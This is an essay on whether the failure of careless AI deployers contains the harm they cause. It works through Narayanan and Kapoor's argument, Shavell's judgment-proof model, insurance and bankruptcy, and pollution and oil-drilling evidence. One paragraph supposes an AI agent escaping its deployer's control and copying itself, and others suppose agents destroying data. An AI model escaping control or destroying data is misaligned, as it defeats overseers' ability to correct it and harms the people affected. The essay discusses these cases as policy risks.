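# When Firm Failure Does and Does Not Contain the Harms of Unsafe AI Deployment

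## The claim that failing firms contain their own harm

Companies that use artificial intelligence carelessly can hurt people. For example, a chatbot might give dangerous medical advice, or an automated agent might wipe a client's records. One view is that this danger largely limits itself because careless companies make expensive mistakes. Their customers leave, courts order them to pay damages, and eventually they close, go bankrupt or sell the business under pressure. Market exit means any such departure from a line of business. If exit comes reliably and soon enough, no careless company can do much damage, and governments have less reason to write special rules for AI.

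The company in question is usually a deployer, a firm that uses an AI system in its product or operations, whether or not it built the model. A model provider is a company whose model other firms build on or rent. Some firms, such as Google, are both.

Buyers can take their money elsewhere, and liability law can make a company pay for the harm it causes. These two pressures are supposed to push careless deployers out of the market. Under a negligence rule, the injured person must show that the company took too little care; under strict liability, the company pays even if it was careful. In October 2026, Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, reported growing support for strict liability, along with doubts that it would work and a worry that it could curtail open-source AI. A month earlier, Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's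 new false dichotomy*, had called for both liability and regulation, as in aviation, and objected to people, including the investor Joe Lonsdale, who favour liability and treat it as a reason not to regulate.

### The argument in *AI as Normal Technology*

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most careful version of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that AI, like electricity and the internet, is transformative but remains a tool that people and institutions can keep under control. The essay discusses market discipline in only a few sentences, but other parts support them, and the combined case looks stronger than any single passage.

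The argument starts from the claim that AI's benefits and risks come about when it is deployed, not when it is developed. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) summarises its thesis this way. Deployment is also when errors begin to cost the deployer money. An organisation therefore tries a system on small matters before trusting it with large ones, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect dangerous systems to fail these early trials. Their example is a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owner would shut it down and redesign it.

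The deployer also has the means to do better. Narayanan and Kapoor list audits, monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a safety threshold, and the security rule of "least privilege", which gives a program access only to what its job requires. In the guide they add that keeping AI under control does not seem particularly hard. They predict that poorly controlled AI will be "too error prone to make business sense", and that market forces will in many cases give companies enough incentive to prevent accidents. They say outright that a company with a poor attitude to accidents will eventually go out of business, but only in passing, while discussing an exception.

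Their main evidence is the self-driving car business, where the cautious Waymo outlasted Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit, and they believe safety was part of the cause. They also point to slow adoption. In an earlier survey of about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour, such as criminal risk scores, they found that most still run on decades-old statistics, and they name safety as a major reason. But they add that regulation often enforces this caution, so not all of it can count as evidence that market forces make firms careful.

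One of their own cases is awkward for the argument. The health software company Epic made a tool for predicting sepsis, and one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. The tool scored well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The error did come to light, as the argument says it should, but only after the tool had been used on patients.

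An AI system can also be unsafe without being error prone. A firm loses money on a system that keeps failing it, but a system that serves its owner well while harming others may be very profitable, and nothing about its performance will drive the owner out of the market. Several of Narayanan and Kapoor's caveats concern such cases.

### Where its authors expect it to fail

Narayanan and Kapoor write that safety regulation should fill any gaps markets leave, and they expect gaps wherever a company can push the cost of poor safety onto others. Economists call such a cost an externality. Where it is large, competition can become a race to the bottom, in which firms that skimp on safety undercut more careful rivals. Narayanan and Kapoor find this pattern in American garment factories, meatpacking plants and steamboats, and in mining and early aviation. In their account, the race ends once regulation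 makes companies bear the cost themselves, through inspections or liability.

These industries are a useful analogy for AI up to a point. Garment workers and steamboat passengers dealt with the companies directly and could in principle have refused the job or the trip. The market still failed because, as Narayanan and Kapoor note, buyers find it hard to judge how safe a product is, and workers find it hard to judge how safe a workplace is. A stranger harmed by an AI system never had the chance to refuse. The history of these industries also doesn't show how fast or how widely AI errors will spread.

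Kolt (2024) argues in the *Washington University Law Review* that companies that build AI underinvest in safety because they are under heavy pressure to outpace their competitors and are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm their systems cause. Kolt is describing developers more than deployers. Deployers are closer to the customers affected by their mistakes, which is part of why Narayanan and Kapoor can be more hopeful.

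Narayanan and Kapoor offer social media as a counterexample to their own argument. The algorithms that choose what users see are a kind of AI, and critics blame them for many social ills. Competition made matters worse because TikTok pressured its rivals to rely more on recommendations. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that market forces were arguably too weak to align revenue with public benefit, and that regulators were slow.

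Narayanan and Kapoor give two reasons why transport went differently. After a crash, people can usually tell whether the product failed, and the company's reputation suffers at once, whereas researchers still dispute how social media has affected people. Transport has also had more than a century to develop safety standards; in the first decades of the automobile, people did not regard safety as the manufacturer's job. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some future uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. The proportion matters a good deal, but nobody knows what it will be.

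A deployer can also be so large that it does irreparable damage before it fails. Their example is an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and, by misbehaving, destroys data on a catastrophic scale. The company will eventually close, but "it might take down civilization with it". They consider the concentration of power a bigger problem than the accident, and they propose decentralisation and resilience, meaning a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it.

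An inconspicuous deployer could also cause a catastrophe if its AI agent escaped its control and copied itself. However unlikely this is, the company's bankruptcy would not shut down the copies. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this scenario as misalignment, meaning AI that acts against the intent of its developer or user, and they consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss.

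### What they have written since

Kapoor and Narayanan have since shifted their emphasis. In the 2025 guide they conceded that they should have been clearer about resilience, which matters for diffuse harms as well as for possible catastrophes. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, May 2026) separates their argument about slow economic change from their argument about misuse, because an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They do not think the transition will be smooth by default, and they name schools, hospitals and power grids among the systems with weak defences. Their remedy is to invest in those defences rather than rely on careless firms failing.

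In a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct unless there is a discontinuity, such as self-improving AI. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a new research organisation and the four theses behind it. Two of these are that institutions need serious reform and that resilience must become central. Market discipline is not among the four. Neither piece retracts the 2025 claim, but they offer less support than the first essay for basing AI policy on market exit.

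### Four things a failure might do

"Containing" harm can mean several things, and a company's failure may achieve one without the others.

- The prospect of failure may deter carelessness beforehand: a start-up tests its diagnostic software for another six months because its owners fear a ruinous lawsuit.
- Failure may stop the harmful activity: a delivery company closes and its robots leave the pavements.
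- It may select, leaving safer firms in the market: hospitals drop the product that went wrong and buy from a more careful rival.
- It may compensate the injured: the company's remaining cash goes to the people its product hurt.

A firm's failure can contain harm in some ways but not others. If a company fails through carelessness, the risk of failure didn't deter it, though its example may deter its rivals. Closing down stops the activity, but it also stops the income from which the company might have paid its victims. Many firms also fail for reasons unrelated to safety, such as running out of investors' money, and when a careful firm fails this way, the market becomes less safe.

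Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about business sense is mostly about deterrence, and their self-driving example is about stopping and selection. They say little about compensation.

### Who bears the loss

How much a firm stands to lose from the harm it causes depends on whom it harms. If a firm sells an AI bookkeeping service and the system corrupts the firm's own accounts, the firm bears the loss and has a strong reason to fix the fault. If the system makes errors in customers' tax returns, the customers can leave, provided they notice the errors and can tell that a competitor is better. If it leaks the bank details of customers' employees, those employees cannot take their business elsewhere, because they don't buy from the firm. This is third-party harm, meaning harm to people who are neither owners nor customers of the firm. Unless the firm's customers act on their behalf, only the law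 can make the firm bear their loss.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, makes a similar distinction. Trout finds that market forces reinforce liability for small risks and for product accidents, which in this literature usually means harm to the buyer, but provide too little discipline for catastrophic accidents that harm third parties. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and proposes compulsory insurance for some AI risks, so this finding supports Trout's own proposal. The point holds regardless, because people who aren't a company's customers can't respond to harm by taking their business elsewhere.

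Limited liability also caps the owners' losses at what they invested, so they do not owe the company's remaining debts. If a company with $20 million in assets and no insurance does $200 million of damage, the owners lose their $20 million and the injured go without the other $180 million. The owners would lose the same amount if the damage were $2 billion. Such a company is judgment-proof, meaning it has too few reachable assets to pay in full for the harm it is liable for. Trout counts this as a source of moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else bears part of the loss, and notes that the prospect of a government bailout also caps what a company stands to lose. Economists have formal models of how much care a judgment-proof firm will take.

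Bankruptcy is the legal process for dealing with a company that cannot pay its debts, and it has two main forms. In a liquidation (Chapter 7 of the US bankruptcy code), a trustee sells what the company owns and pays creditors in an order set by law, and the business normally stops operating. In a reorganization (Chapter 11), the company usually keeps operating while it works out a plan to pay part of what it owes. When a court confirms the plan, the company generally receives a discharge, which cancels its old debts beyond what the plan promises to pay. A US corporation that liquidates gets no discharge, but it has no assets left for creditors to pursue. Lenders who hold a claim on a particular asset, such as a building, are paid first from that asset. Most injury victims are unsecured creditors, who hold no such claim and can collect from the asset only after those lenders are paid.

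So bankruptcy may not end the harm a company causes. A deployer that reorganizes may keep doing the same thing with fewer debts, and if it is liquidated, a buyer may restart its software.

### What the argument needs

For failure to contain harm in the full sense, five conditions have to hold.

1. Someone can trace the harm to the firm. Without that, neither customers nor courts can punish it, which is the social media problem. Tracing can go well: Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, describes a German court ruling that made Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check for themselves. But somebody has to know about the harm first, and LawAI, in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, cites incidents from May and June 2026 as examples of the risk of underreporting.

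2. The harm, and the bill for it, arrive before the company has paid out its profits. Money that has gone to shareholders as dividends or to managers as bonuses is hard to get back. Delay is normal, too. Marcus told a US Senate hearing in 2023 that litigation can take a decade or more, and a young AI company may not last that long.

3. The harm is smaller than the firm's assets. Beyond that point extra damage costs the owners nothing, so the threat of failure gives them no more reason to prevent a catastrophe than to prevent an accident just big enough to ruin them. The victims' share of each dollar lost also shrinks as the damage grows.

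4. The harm ends when the firm does. A fleet of delivery robots passes this test if nobody buys it. Stolen personal data does not, and neither does an AI model that other people have already copied.

5. The harm does not strike the firm's rivals at the same time. Selection needs a safer competitor still standing, and competitors that rent the same model may share the same flaw. Narayanan and Kapoor raise this danger themselves when they argue against confining powerful AI to a few companies: an attacker who finds a weakness in one model can exploit it in every application that relies on it, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

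## What economic models predict for a firm that can lose only its own assets

The prospect of failure deters carelessness only if a firm's owners expect to lose more by being careless than they save. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the legal economist Steven Shavell worked out when this is true for injurers whose assets are smaller than the harm they might do. Much later work on the subject starts from his model.

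### Shavell's model

A firm decides how much to spend on care, x. More care lowers the probability of an accident, p(x), though each further dollar lowers it by less. An accident does harm of a fixed size, h. The best x for society is the one that minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm, which is the harm multiplied by its probability:

x + p(x) × h

Under strict liability, a firm rich enough to pay for everything faces this same sum and chooses the same x. A firm with assets of y can never pay more than y. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, writes its costs as

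x + p(x) × min(y, h)

where min(y, h) means the firm's assets or the harm, whichever is smaller.

Suppose a deployer with $10 million in assets and no insurance runs an AI system that could do $100 million of harm to strangers. The chance of such an accident is 2% a year, but the company could cut it to 0.5% by spending $0.5 million a year on testing and monitoring. This would reduce expected harm by $1.5 million a year (1.5% of $100 million), three times what it costs. But the company can lose only $10 million, so its own expected loss would fall by just $0.15 million a year (1.5% of $10 million). That is less than the cost of testing and monitoring, so the company doesn't do it.

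The firm would take care only if 1.5% of its assets exceeded $0.5 million, which requires assets above about $33 million. Shavell proves the general result that, under strict liability, a firm with very few assets takes no care, and beyond a certain point care rises with assets. In this model, managers know the risk precisely and expect the firm to be liable whenever it causes harm. In practice, managers may underestimate the risk and victims may never find out who harmed them, so the incentive to take care could easily be weaker.

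The firm also has too much incentive to run the system. If it skips the care, the expected harm to others is $2 million a year, but its expected liability is only $0.2 million (2% of $10 million), so it expects to profit from running any system that earns more than $0.2 million. Even with care, the system costs society $1 million a year, half for the care and half for the remaining harm. A system that earns $0.6 million a year therefore shouldn't run, but its owners gain $0.4 million by running it without the care. In Shavell's example, an electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions in damage, because the company can lose only the $100 million.

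A negligence rule does somewhat better in theory, because a firm that takes proper care owes nothing, whereas under strict liability care only makes liability less likely. The deployer would then choose between spending $0.5 million on care and running a 2% risk of losing all its assets. It would take care once its assets passed $25 million, instead of $33 million under strict liability, but with $10 million it would still skip the care. The advantage also depends on courts knowing what proper care is, and for a new kind of AI system they may not.

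A company with billions in assets has a full incentive to guard against a $100 million accident. For companies of that size, as Trout notes, the problem arises only with large catastrophes. Small deployers face it with much smaller accidents. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2024) applies Shavell's argument to start-ups that sell AI legal advice. Such a company can serve thousands of people at little cost, and a systematic error could produce claims many times larger than its funds. In older industries, a firm usually needed a large plant to cause great harm, and creditors could seize the plant. A small software company may have no comparable asset.

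### What compulsory insurance changes

The $10 million firm would not choose to buy full insurance. At a fair price, $100 million of cover costs a careless firm $2 million a year, and nine tenths of that pays for harm that would otherwise fall on other people. But if the law requires the firm to buy full insurance, and the insurer can see how much care the firm takes, the premium is $2 million without care and $0.5 million with it. Care again saves the firm $1.5 million and costs $0.5 million, so the firm takes it. The size of the firm's assets no longer matters, as long as it can pay the premium. The system that earns $0.6 million is no longer worth running, and any accident victims receive full payment.

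These predictions all depend on what the insurer can observe. If it cannot tell careful firms from careless ones, it has to charge them the same. A fully insured firm then gains nothing financially by preventing accidents, and Shavell concludes that it will take no care. This can be worse than having no insurance. A firm with $50 million in assets would take care if it were uninsured, because 1.5% of its assets is $0.75 million, but it would stop once it was fully insured at a flat price.

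The table gives the yearly cost of each choice in the example, counting care, premiums and expected losses.

| Who bears the cost | No care | Care | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $2.0 million | $1.0 million | Care |
| Uninsured firm with $10 million | $0.2 million | $0.55 million | No care |
| Uninsured firm with $50 million | $1.0 million | $0.75 million | Care |
| Fully insured firm, premium depends on care | $2.0 million | $1.0 million | Care |
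| Fully insured firm, flat premium | $2.0 million | $2.5 million | No care |

Even the flat premium helps, because it drives out every firm whose system earns less than $2 million a year. Partial cover, however, can give a firm even less reason to be careful, as Shavell describes in the later article. If the $10 million firm buys $50 million of cover for $1 million, a $100 million accident still ruins it, but it now has only $9 million to lose.

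The government could instead bar firms with too few assets, which in the example means less than about $33 million. This would shut out the careless $10 million firm, but also a small firm whose system is so valuable that it could easily afford the $1 million annual cost of care and the remaining harm. Shavell finds that a well-chosen insurance requirement is better than the best asset requirement if insurers can observe care, but that either may be better if they can't.

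### Beard's objection

Shavell assumed that taking care doesn't use up money that could go to victims. This is reasonable when care means staying alert while driving, but a company's care mostly costs money. Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, showed that a firm facing possible bankruptcy can then take too much care instead of too little.

Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, explain why a dollar of care can cost a firm less than a dollar. If an accident would take all of the firm's assets, its creditors, including the victims, cannot collect the money it has already spent on care. The firm would have lost that money anyway if an accident occurred, which happens with probability p. A dollar of care therefore costs the firm only 1 − p dollars on average, and its creditors in effect pay the rest.

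This subsidy is large when accidents are likely. For example, a firm with $10 million in assets might have a 60% chance of causing $10 million of harm, and be able to cut that chance to 50% by spending $1.2 million on care. Without the care, the firm expects to lose $6 million. With it, the firm spends $1.2 million and has a 50% chance of losing its remaining $8.8 million, for an expected total of $5.6 million. The firm therefore buys the care, which leaves society worse off because the care costs more than the $1 million of expected harm it prevents.

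Shavell replied in a footnote to the 2005 article that the effect matters less the lower the probability of harm. It is tiny for the AI deployer, whose accident risk with care is 0.5%, so creditors fund only 0.5% of the $0.5 million, or $2,500 a year. This lowers the assets at which the firm starts to take care from about $33.3 million to $33.2 million. Beard is right about accidents that are both likely and ruinous, but Shavell's result holds for rare disasters, where the argument about market exit is weakest.

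The objection also applies to only some precautions and some firms. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest (2004), in *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, found that firms overspend only on precautions that make accidents less likely, and that the poorest firms still do too little. Firms have much less reason to pay for precautions that limit the damage once an accident has begun. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest (2003), in *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies*, compare a ship's navigation equipment with its lifeboats. Better navigation helps a shipowner avoid losing everything. Lifeboats only make a wreck less deadly, so an owner who will be ruined either way gains nothing financially by buying them.

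Many AI safeguards, like lifeboats, limit the harm from an accident without making the accident less likely. Examples are backups, limits on how many records an agent can delete, and the circuit breakers that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Suppose one of these costs $0.5 million a year and leaves the accident risk at 2% but holds the harm to $40 million instead of $100 million. It reduces expected harm by $1.2 million a year, but it is worth nothing to the firm with $10 million, which would lose all its assets in either accident. By Dari Mattiacci and de Geest's formula, a firm needs $65 million in assets before it will buy the safeguard, about twice what it needs before it will pay for the testing in the original example. So a judgment-proof firm may neglect containment even when it takes some steps to prevent accidents.

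### Customers and strangers

Buyers can give a firm some of the incentive to take care that the courts cannot. Suppose the deployer's $100 million accident would hurt its own customers, who understand the risk and know that the firm could pay them only $10 million. They expect uncompensated losses of $1.8 million a year without care (2% of $90 million) and $0.45 million with care, so together they would pay up to $1.35 million a year more for the careful service. With the firm's own saving of $0.15 million, the reward for taking care is $1.5 million a year, which equals its value to society, so the firm takes care even though its assets haven't changed.

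If the victims are strangers, the $1.35 million disappears. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) gives the examples of fishermen harmed by an oil spill and homeowners hurt by an explosion at a chemical factory. Polinsky and Shavell are sceptical of liability for harm to customers, at least for widely sold products such as cars and drugs, because sales already suffer when these products hurt people, regulators watch them, and legal expenses exceed what victims receive. They think the case for liability to strangers is stronger.

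Polinsky and Shavell's argument about customers depends on buyers finding out about the risk. A widely used chatbot gets a lot of attention from journalists and researchers, but a specialised tool sold to a few dozen housing agencies probably won't get much. Polinsky and Shavell themselves expect market forces to be weaker for products with limited sales.

Some customers are hardly better able to protect themselves than strangers are. People often buy AI legal advice because they can't afford a lawyer, and without one they can't easily tell good advice from bad. Amir and colleagues add that a service can work well for most users, and so keep a good reputation, while a few suffer disastrous losses. Many companies that sell this advice also disclaim liability in their terms of service.

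Competition can increase or reduce the care firms take. In the theoretical work that Trout surveys, firms whose products are close substitutes may compete on safety, sometimes to excess, because a safer product wins customers from rivals. Firms with little competition behave more like monopolists and take less care. But a crowded market can discourage safety research, since research costs the same however many customers a firm has. Suppose a $0.5 million research programme would save a single dominant firm $1.5 million in liability. If five equal firms shared the market, each would save only $0.3 million, and none would pay for the programme alone. They could share the cost, but each would do better to wait for a rival to do the research and then copy it.

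Reputation can partly make up for what buyers don't know about a product. Trout reports that this works less well as the number of competitors grows, whether each firm has its own reputation or the whole industry shares one.

In the simplest models of harm to strangers, competition does not reduce care as long as liability makes firms pay in full, but a judgment-proof firm doesn't pay in full. The careful deployer in the example has costs $0.35 million a year higher than its careless rival's, even after counting the lower risk of ruin, and its product is no better for the buyer. If the two compete on price, the careless one has the advantage. This is the race to the bottom that Narayanan and Kapoor describe in older industries. A firm may still lose some customers after a scandal, because they disapprove or fear being sued themselves, but this pressure begins only once the harm is known.

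### How quickly accidents remove careless firms

Even if the threat of ruin changes nobody's behaviour, accidents might still remove careless firms one at a time, but with the same numbers this would be very slow. Suppose 100 careless and 100 careful firms open in the same year, and any accident closes the firm responsible. After ten years, about 82 careless firms and 95 careful ones remain, so the careful firms' share has risen from 50% to 54%. Reaching 90% would take about 145 years.

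By the tenth year, each surviving careless firm has also saved $5 million, half of what it started with. It can use the money to cut prices or hire salespeople. If this lets careless firms grow just over 1.5 percentage points a year faster than careful ones, their growth offsets their failures and their market share doesn't shrink. Meanwhile, the 18 or so accidents among them have done about $1.8 billion of harm. The firms responsible could have paid about $180 million of that from the $10 million each began with.

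Selection removes careless firms far more effectively when accidents are common. If the yearly risk is 20% for careless firms and 5% for careful ones, then out of 100 of each, about 11 careless and 60 careful firms remain after ten years, so careful firms make up 85% of the survivors. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument fits this kind of case, because a system that goes badly wrong every few years will probably put its owner out of business. Trout adds that overconfident managers are less likely to last when accidents are frequent and severe.

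A clean record is also very weak evidence of care when accidents are rare. Suppose a hospital thinks a supplier is equally likely to be careful or careless, then learns that the supplier has had no accidents in ten years. The hospital should raise its estimate that the supplier is careful from 50% to only 54%, because most careless suppliers have a clean record too. Reputation is therefore weakest for rare disasters, where liability also fails. The hospital would learn much more from audits and reports of near misses.

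The calculation leaves out new firms, which may be as careless as those they replace. It also assumes that accidents are independent, but they may not be if many firms rely on the same AI model.

### Owners with little left to lose

So far, the example has counted only the firm's current assets as what the owners could lose. If the firm fails, they also lose its future profits. Trout discusses a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which this gives firms a "survival motive". If the deployer's future profits are worth $25 million today, the owners have $35 million at stake, including the firm's $10 million in assets, and the $0.5 million for care becomes worth spending. Evans and Gilpatric find that a firm may even take more care than is efficient when lawsuits are the main threat to its survival.

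When weak sales are the main threat to a firm, its wish to survive discourages spending on care, because that spending brings failure closer. Care can then fall even below the level Shavell's model predicts. A start-up with six months of cash left is more likely to worry about its next funding round than about a 2% accident risk. Its possible outcomes may also be more extreme than Evans and Gilpatric assume, since it could be worth a fortune if its product succeeds and almost nothing otherwise. In that case, as Trout notes, care may rise and fall as assets grow.

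Debt can give the owners of a nearly insolvent company a reason to gamble. Suppose a company has $10 million in cash and must repay lenders $12 million in a year. If it does nothing, the lenders take everything. Its owners could instead spend the cash on rushing out an untested AI product that has a 20% chance of leaving the company worth $25 million and an 80% chance of leaving it worth $2 million. The company would then be worth $6.6 million on average, $3.4 million less than if it did nothing. But the owners keep $13 million if the product succeeds and lose nothing if it fails, so the gamble is worth $2.6 million to them. The lenders' expected repayment falls from $10 million to $4 million. Any harm the product does to other people is an additional loss that the owners have no financial reason to consider.

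Lenders know about this danger and can charge more, restrict what the company does with its cash or demand early repayment. People who might be injured can't negotiate such terms. Some evidence suggests that financial distress makes firms more dangerous to outsiders. Ohlrogge (2023), in *Down the Tubes*, found that illegal water pollution rose by half as firms approached bankruptcy, and Bellon and Boualam (2024), in *Pollution-Shifting vs. Downscaling*, found a similar pattern in oil and gas.

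In *Looting* (1993), the economists George Akerlof and Paul Romer described owners who, unlike those who gamble, don't hope that the firm will survive. They argued that owners who can take more out of a firm than it would be worth under honest management will do so and leave the debts to others. Such owners care about how much cash they can extract before the firm collapses, not whether its projects make sense. The paper's best-known example is the American savings and loan associations of the 1980s. The government insured the deposits, so depositors had little reason to watch what happened to their money, and lax accounting rules let owners report profits that didn't exist and pay themselves accordingly.

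AI companies are only partly comparable to banks with insured deposits. No government guarantees their loans, and investors who expect looting won't fund them. But a company could raise money from its customers instead, by selling subscriptions to a service it knows is dangerous, paying the revenue out to its owners as it comes in, and closing when the lawsuits begin. The people it injured would be in much the same position as the deposit insurer, because they would bear the loss without having agreed to lend anything.

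Owners can get a similar result without planning to fail. Suppose the careless deployer earns $3 million a year and pays all of it to shareholders. After ten years they have received $30 million, and there is an 82% chance that no accident has happened. If one happens in the eleventh year, the victims can claim the $10 million still in the company. Courts can sometimes recover payments that a company made while insolvent, but this company was solvent when it made them, because it had $10 million and a 2% chance of owing $100 million counts as a debt of roughly $2 million.

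## Evidence from pollution and oil

In Shavell's model, a firm takes less care when its owners have less to lose. To test this, economists have looked for laws and court rulings that suddenly changed how much owners or lenders could lose. Comparing rich firms with poor ones is not a good test, because poor firms may also have older equipment or weaker managers. Some of the best examples come from American factories and oil fields, where government agencies keep detailed records of pollution and most of the people harmed are neighbours, not customers.

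### A ruling that protected parent companies

Under a 1980 law known as Superfund, the US government can make a polluter clean up a toxic site even after the site has closed. The average clean-up costs $43 million. Many factories belong to subsidiaries, which are companies owned by a parent company, and some subsidiaries can't afford the clean-up. Until 1998, whether the parent had to pay depended on where the factory was. In some regions, federal appeals courts held a parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary, or even if it only had the power to. In others, they held a parent liable only if it had abused the corporate form, for example to commit fraud. In 1998, the Supreme Court rejected the broader rules in *United States v. Bestfoods*. A parent that ran the polluting site itself could still be liable, but ordinary supervision of a subsidiary was no longer enough to make it so.

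The ruling gave new protection to the parent companies of about half the country's reporting plants and changed little for the rest. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) uses a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change in emissions at plants whose parents gained protection with the change at similar plants elsewhere. It covers the plants of 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003. Toxic emissions into the ground rose by 5–9% in the first group relative to the second.

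Plants in those regions also cut pollution-reducing changes to equipment and processes by 15–17%. Output and employment barely changed, so the extra pollution seems to have come from taking less care rather than producing more. Akey and Appel therefore found no sign of the excess activity that Shavell's model also predicts. They think this is because preventing or cleaning up ground pollution mostly requires fixed spending, which doesn't depend on how much a plant produces.

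A parent's liability matters only if its subsidiary can't pay, so the effect should be strongest among financially weak subsidiaries, and it was. Emissions rose at subsidiaries with below-median credit scores but not at those with better scores. Among plants with publicly traded parents, the increase was about three times as large when the parent was closer to financial distress. Emissions did not rise at plants without a parent, so local economic conditions are unlikely to explain the result. Investors also seem to have understood what was at stake. In the days after the Supreme Court heard the case, shares in the most exposed parents gained roughly 1% more than those of other parents, though there was no further gain when the court announced its decision.

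The 5–9% figure is inexact because nearly 85% of the observations show no ground emissions and the study measures emissions on a logarithmic scale. The percentage is relative to the average on that scale, so it doesn't mean that 5–9% more pounds of chemicals went into the ground. The result holds among plants that were already polluting the ground before the ruling. The comparisons between strong and weak companies are less reliable, because the plants in protected and unprotected regions differed in other ways within those groups. Akey and Appel also point out that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) may have become less willing to pursue subsidiaries that couldn't pay, so some of the effect may reflect weaker enforcement.

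In his *Discussion* (2019) of the study, Oren Sussman praises its execution but suspects that lawmakers and regulators later responded to the ruling, which might have offset some of its effect. He adds that the same problem can arise without a parent company, whenever a polluter cannot afford to clean up its pollution. One remedy already exists for ships, whose owners can meet a federal requirement by showing that an insurer has guaranteed to pay for oil spills up to a set amount.

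### Moving dangerous work to small firms

A company that fears a large liability might also hand the dangerous work to a smaller firm. According to Akey and Appel, the economists Ringleb and Wiggins argued in 1990 that the risk of large liabilities encourages companies to split off stages of production. If so, stricter liability could push dangerous work towards smaller firms, which it deters less.

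The number of small firms in a dangerous industry doesn't show whether companies are using them to avoid liability. Companies also set up separate entities to save tax or to raise money more flexibly, and a small firm may be better at a specialised job. Evidence that the work became less safe after it moved to a small firm would be more telling.

*Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) tracks hundreds of thousands of transfers of oil and gas wells between 1992 and 2023. Wells change hands more often as they age and earn less, and the least valuable wells are especially likely to go to the least valuable firms. After a transfer, a well produces about as much as comparable wells but is less likely to be plugged (sealed to prevent leaks). Sellers aren't necessarily trying to escape liability, since buyers may be able to run old wells at lower cost, but the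 job of plugging the well still passes to a firm that is less likely to do it.

### Making Texas oil drillers pay in advance

In June 2001, Texas passed a law requiring every oil and gas driller to post a bond or buy insurance that would cover environmental costs if the driller went bankrupt. The requirement took effect in March 2002, and each firm had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence. Four fifths of drillers earned less than about $1.05 million a year, and one fifth earned less than $27,000. Insurers set premiums according to a driller's finances and safety record, so careless firms had to pay more.

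Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the change to measure how much bankruptcy protection had mattered. The paper's online appendix gives the share of firms producing before 1997 that left the industry in each March-to-February year.

| Size of firm | 2001 | 2002 (rule takes effect) | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
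| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |
| All firms | 9.2% | 14.9% | 5.5% |

Boomhower estimates that the rule itself raised the exit rate by 5 to 7 percentage points. Output fell by about 5% among the smallest 80% of firms. Many small drillers sold their better wells instead of closing them. Among the smallest 60% of firms, 12.8% of the most productive leases were transferred while the rule was taking effect, compared with 3.9% in the surrounding years. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records.

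Drilling also became safer. Violations of water protection rules fell by about 23%. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), a summary of the research, notes that this decline came from small drillers, while large ones showed no meaningful change. The number of wells that departing firms left for the state to deal with fell from about 16 a month to about 3. Blowouts (uncontrolled releases of oil or gas) fell by 69% per active drilling rig.

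The figure for violations is uncertain, since the margin of error runs from almost no change to a fall of nearly 40%. The simplest estimates also compare Texas before and after the law, so something else might have changed at the same time. Boomhower checked the other drilling rules that Texas introduced in 2001 and 2002 and found them mostly procedural. Boomhower also used neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison for exits, blowouts and output, but not for violations. With that comparison, exits rose by an estimated 7.5 percentage points and blowouts still fell by 51%. Output fell by an estimated 7%, though the margin of error included a small increase.

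Of the four things that failure might achieve, selection worked best here. The small drillers with the worst records left, and safer firms took over much of their production. But this happened because Texas made drillers pay for their risks in advance. Until then, competition and the threat of lawsuits had let the drillers with the worst records stay in business. Many of the firms that left did so because they couldn't afford, or didn't want to pay, to cover the harm they might do, even though they hadn't caused a disaster or lost a lawsuit.

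### Giving lenders a reason to care

Lenders can influence how a company behaves, but pollution concerns them only if it threatens their money. For a long time, US courts often treated a bankrupt company's duty to clean up a site as a debt that Chapter 11 bankruptcy could cancel. Lenders then recovered more, and taxpayers were left to pay for the clean-up. In July 2008, however, a federal court in Illinois ruled that bankruptcy hadn't cancelled the clean-up duty of Apex Oil, which had filed in 1987. The government had sued Apex's successor under a waste law that allowed it to demand a clean-up but not money, so the court held that the duty wasn't a debt. Apex lost its appeal.

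After the ruling, a company in bankruptcy might have to pay for a clean-up before it repaid its lenders. In *Environmental Liabilities, Borrowing Costs, and Pollution Prevention Activities*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2022) studied 563 public companies with 5,575 facilities between 2004 and 2012. They expected the ruling to matter most for companies that were both close to bankruptcy and emitting large amounts of the chemicals covered by that waste law.

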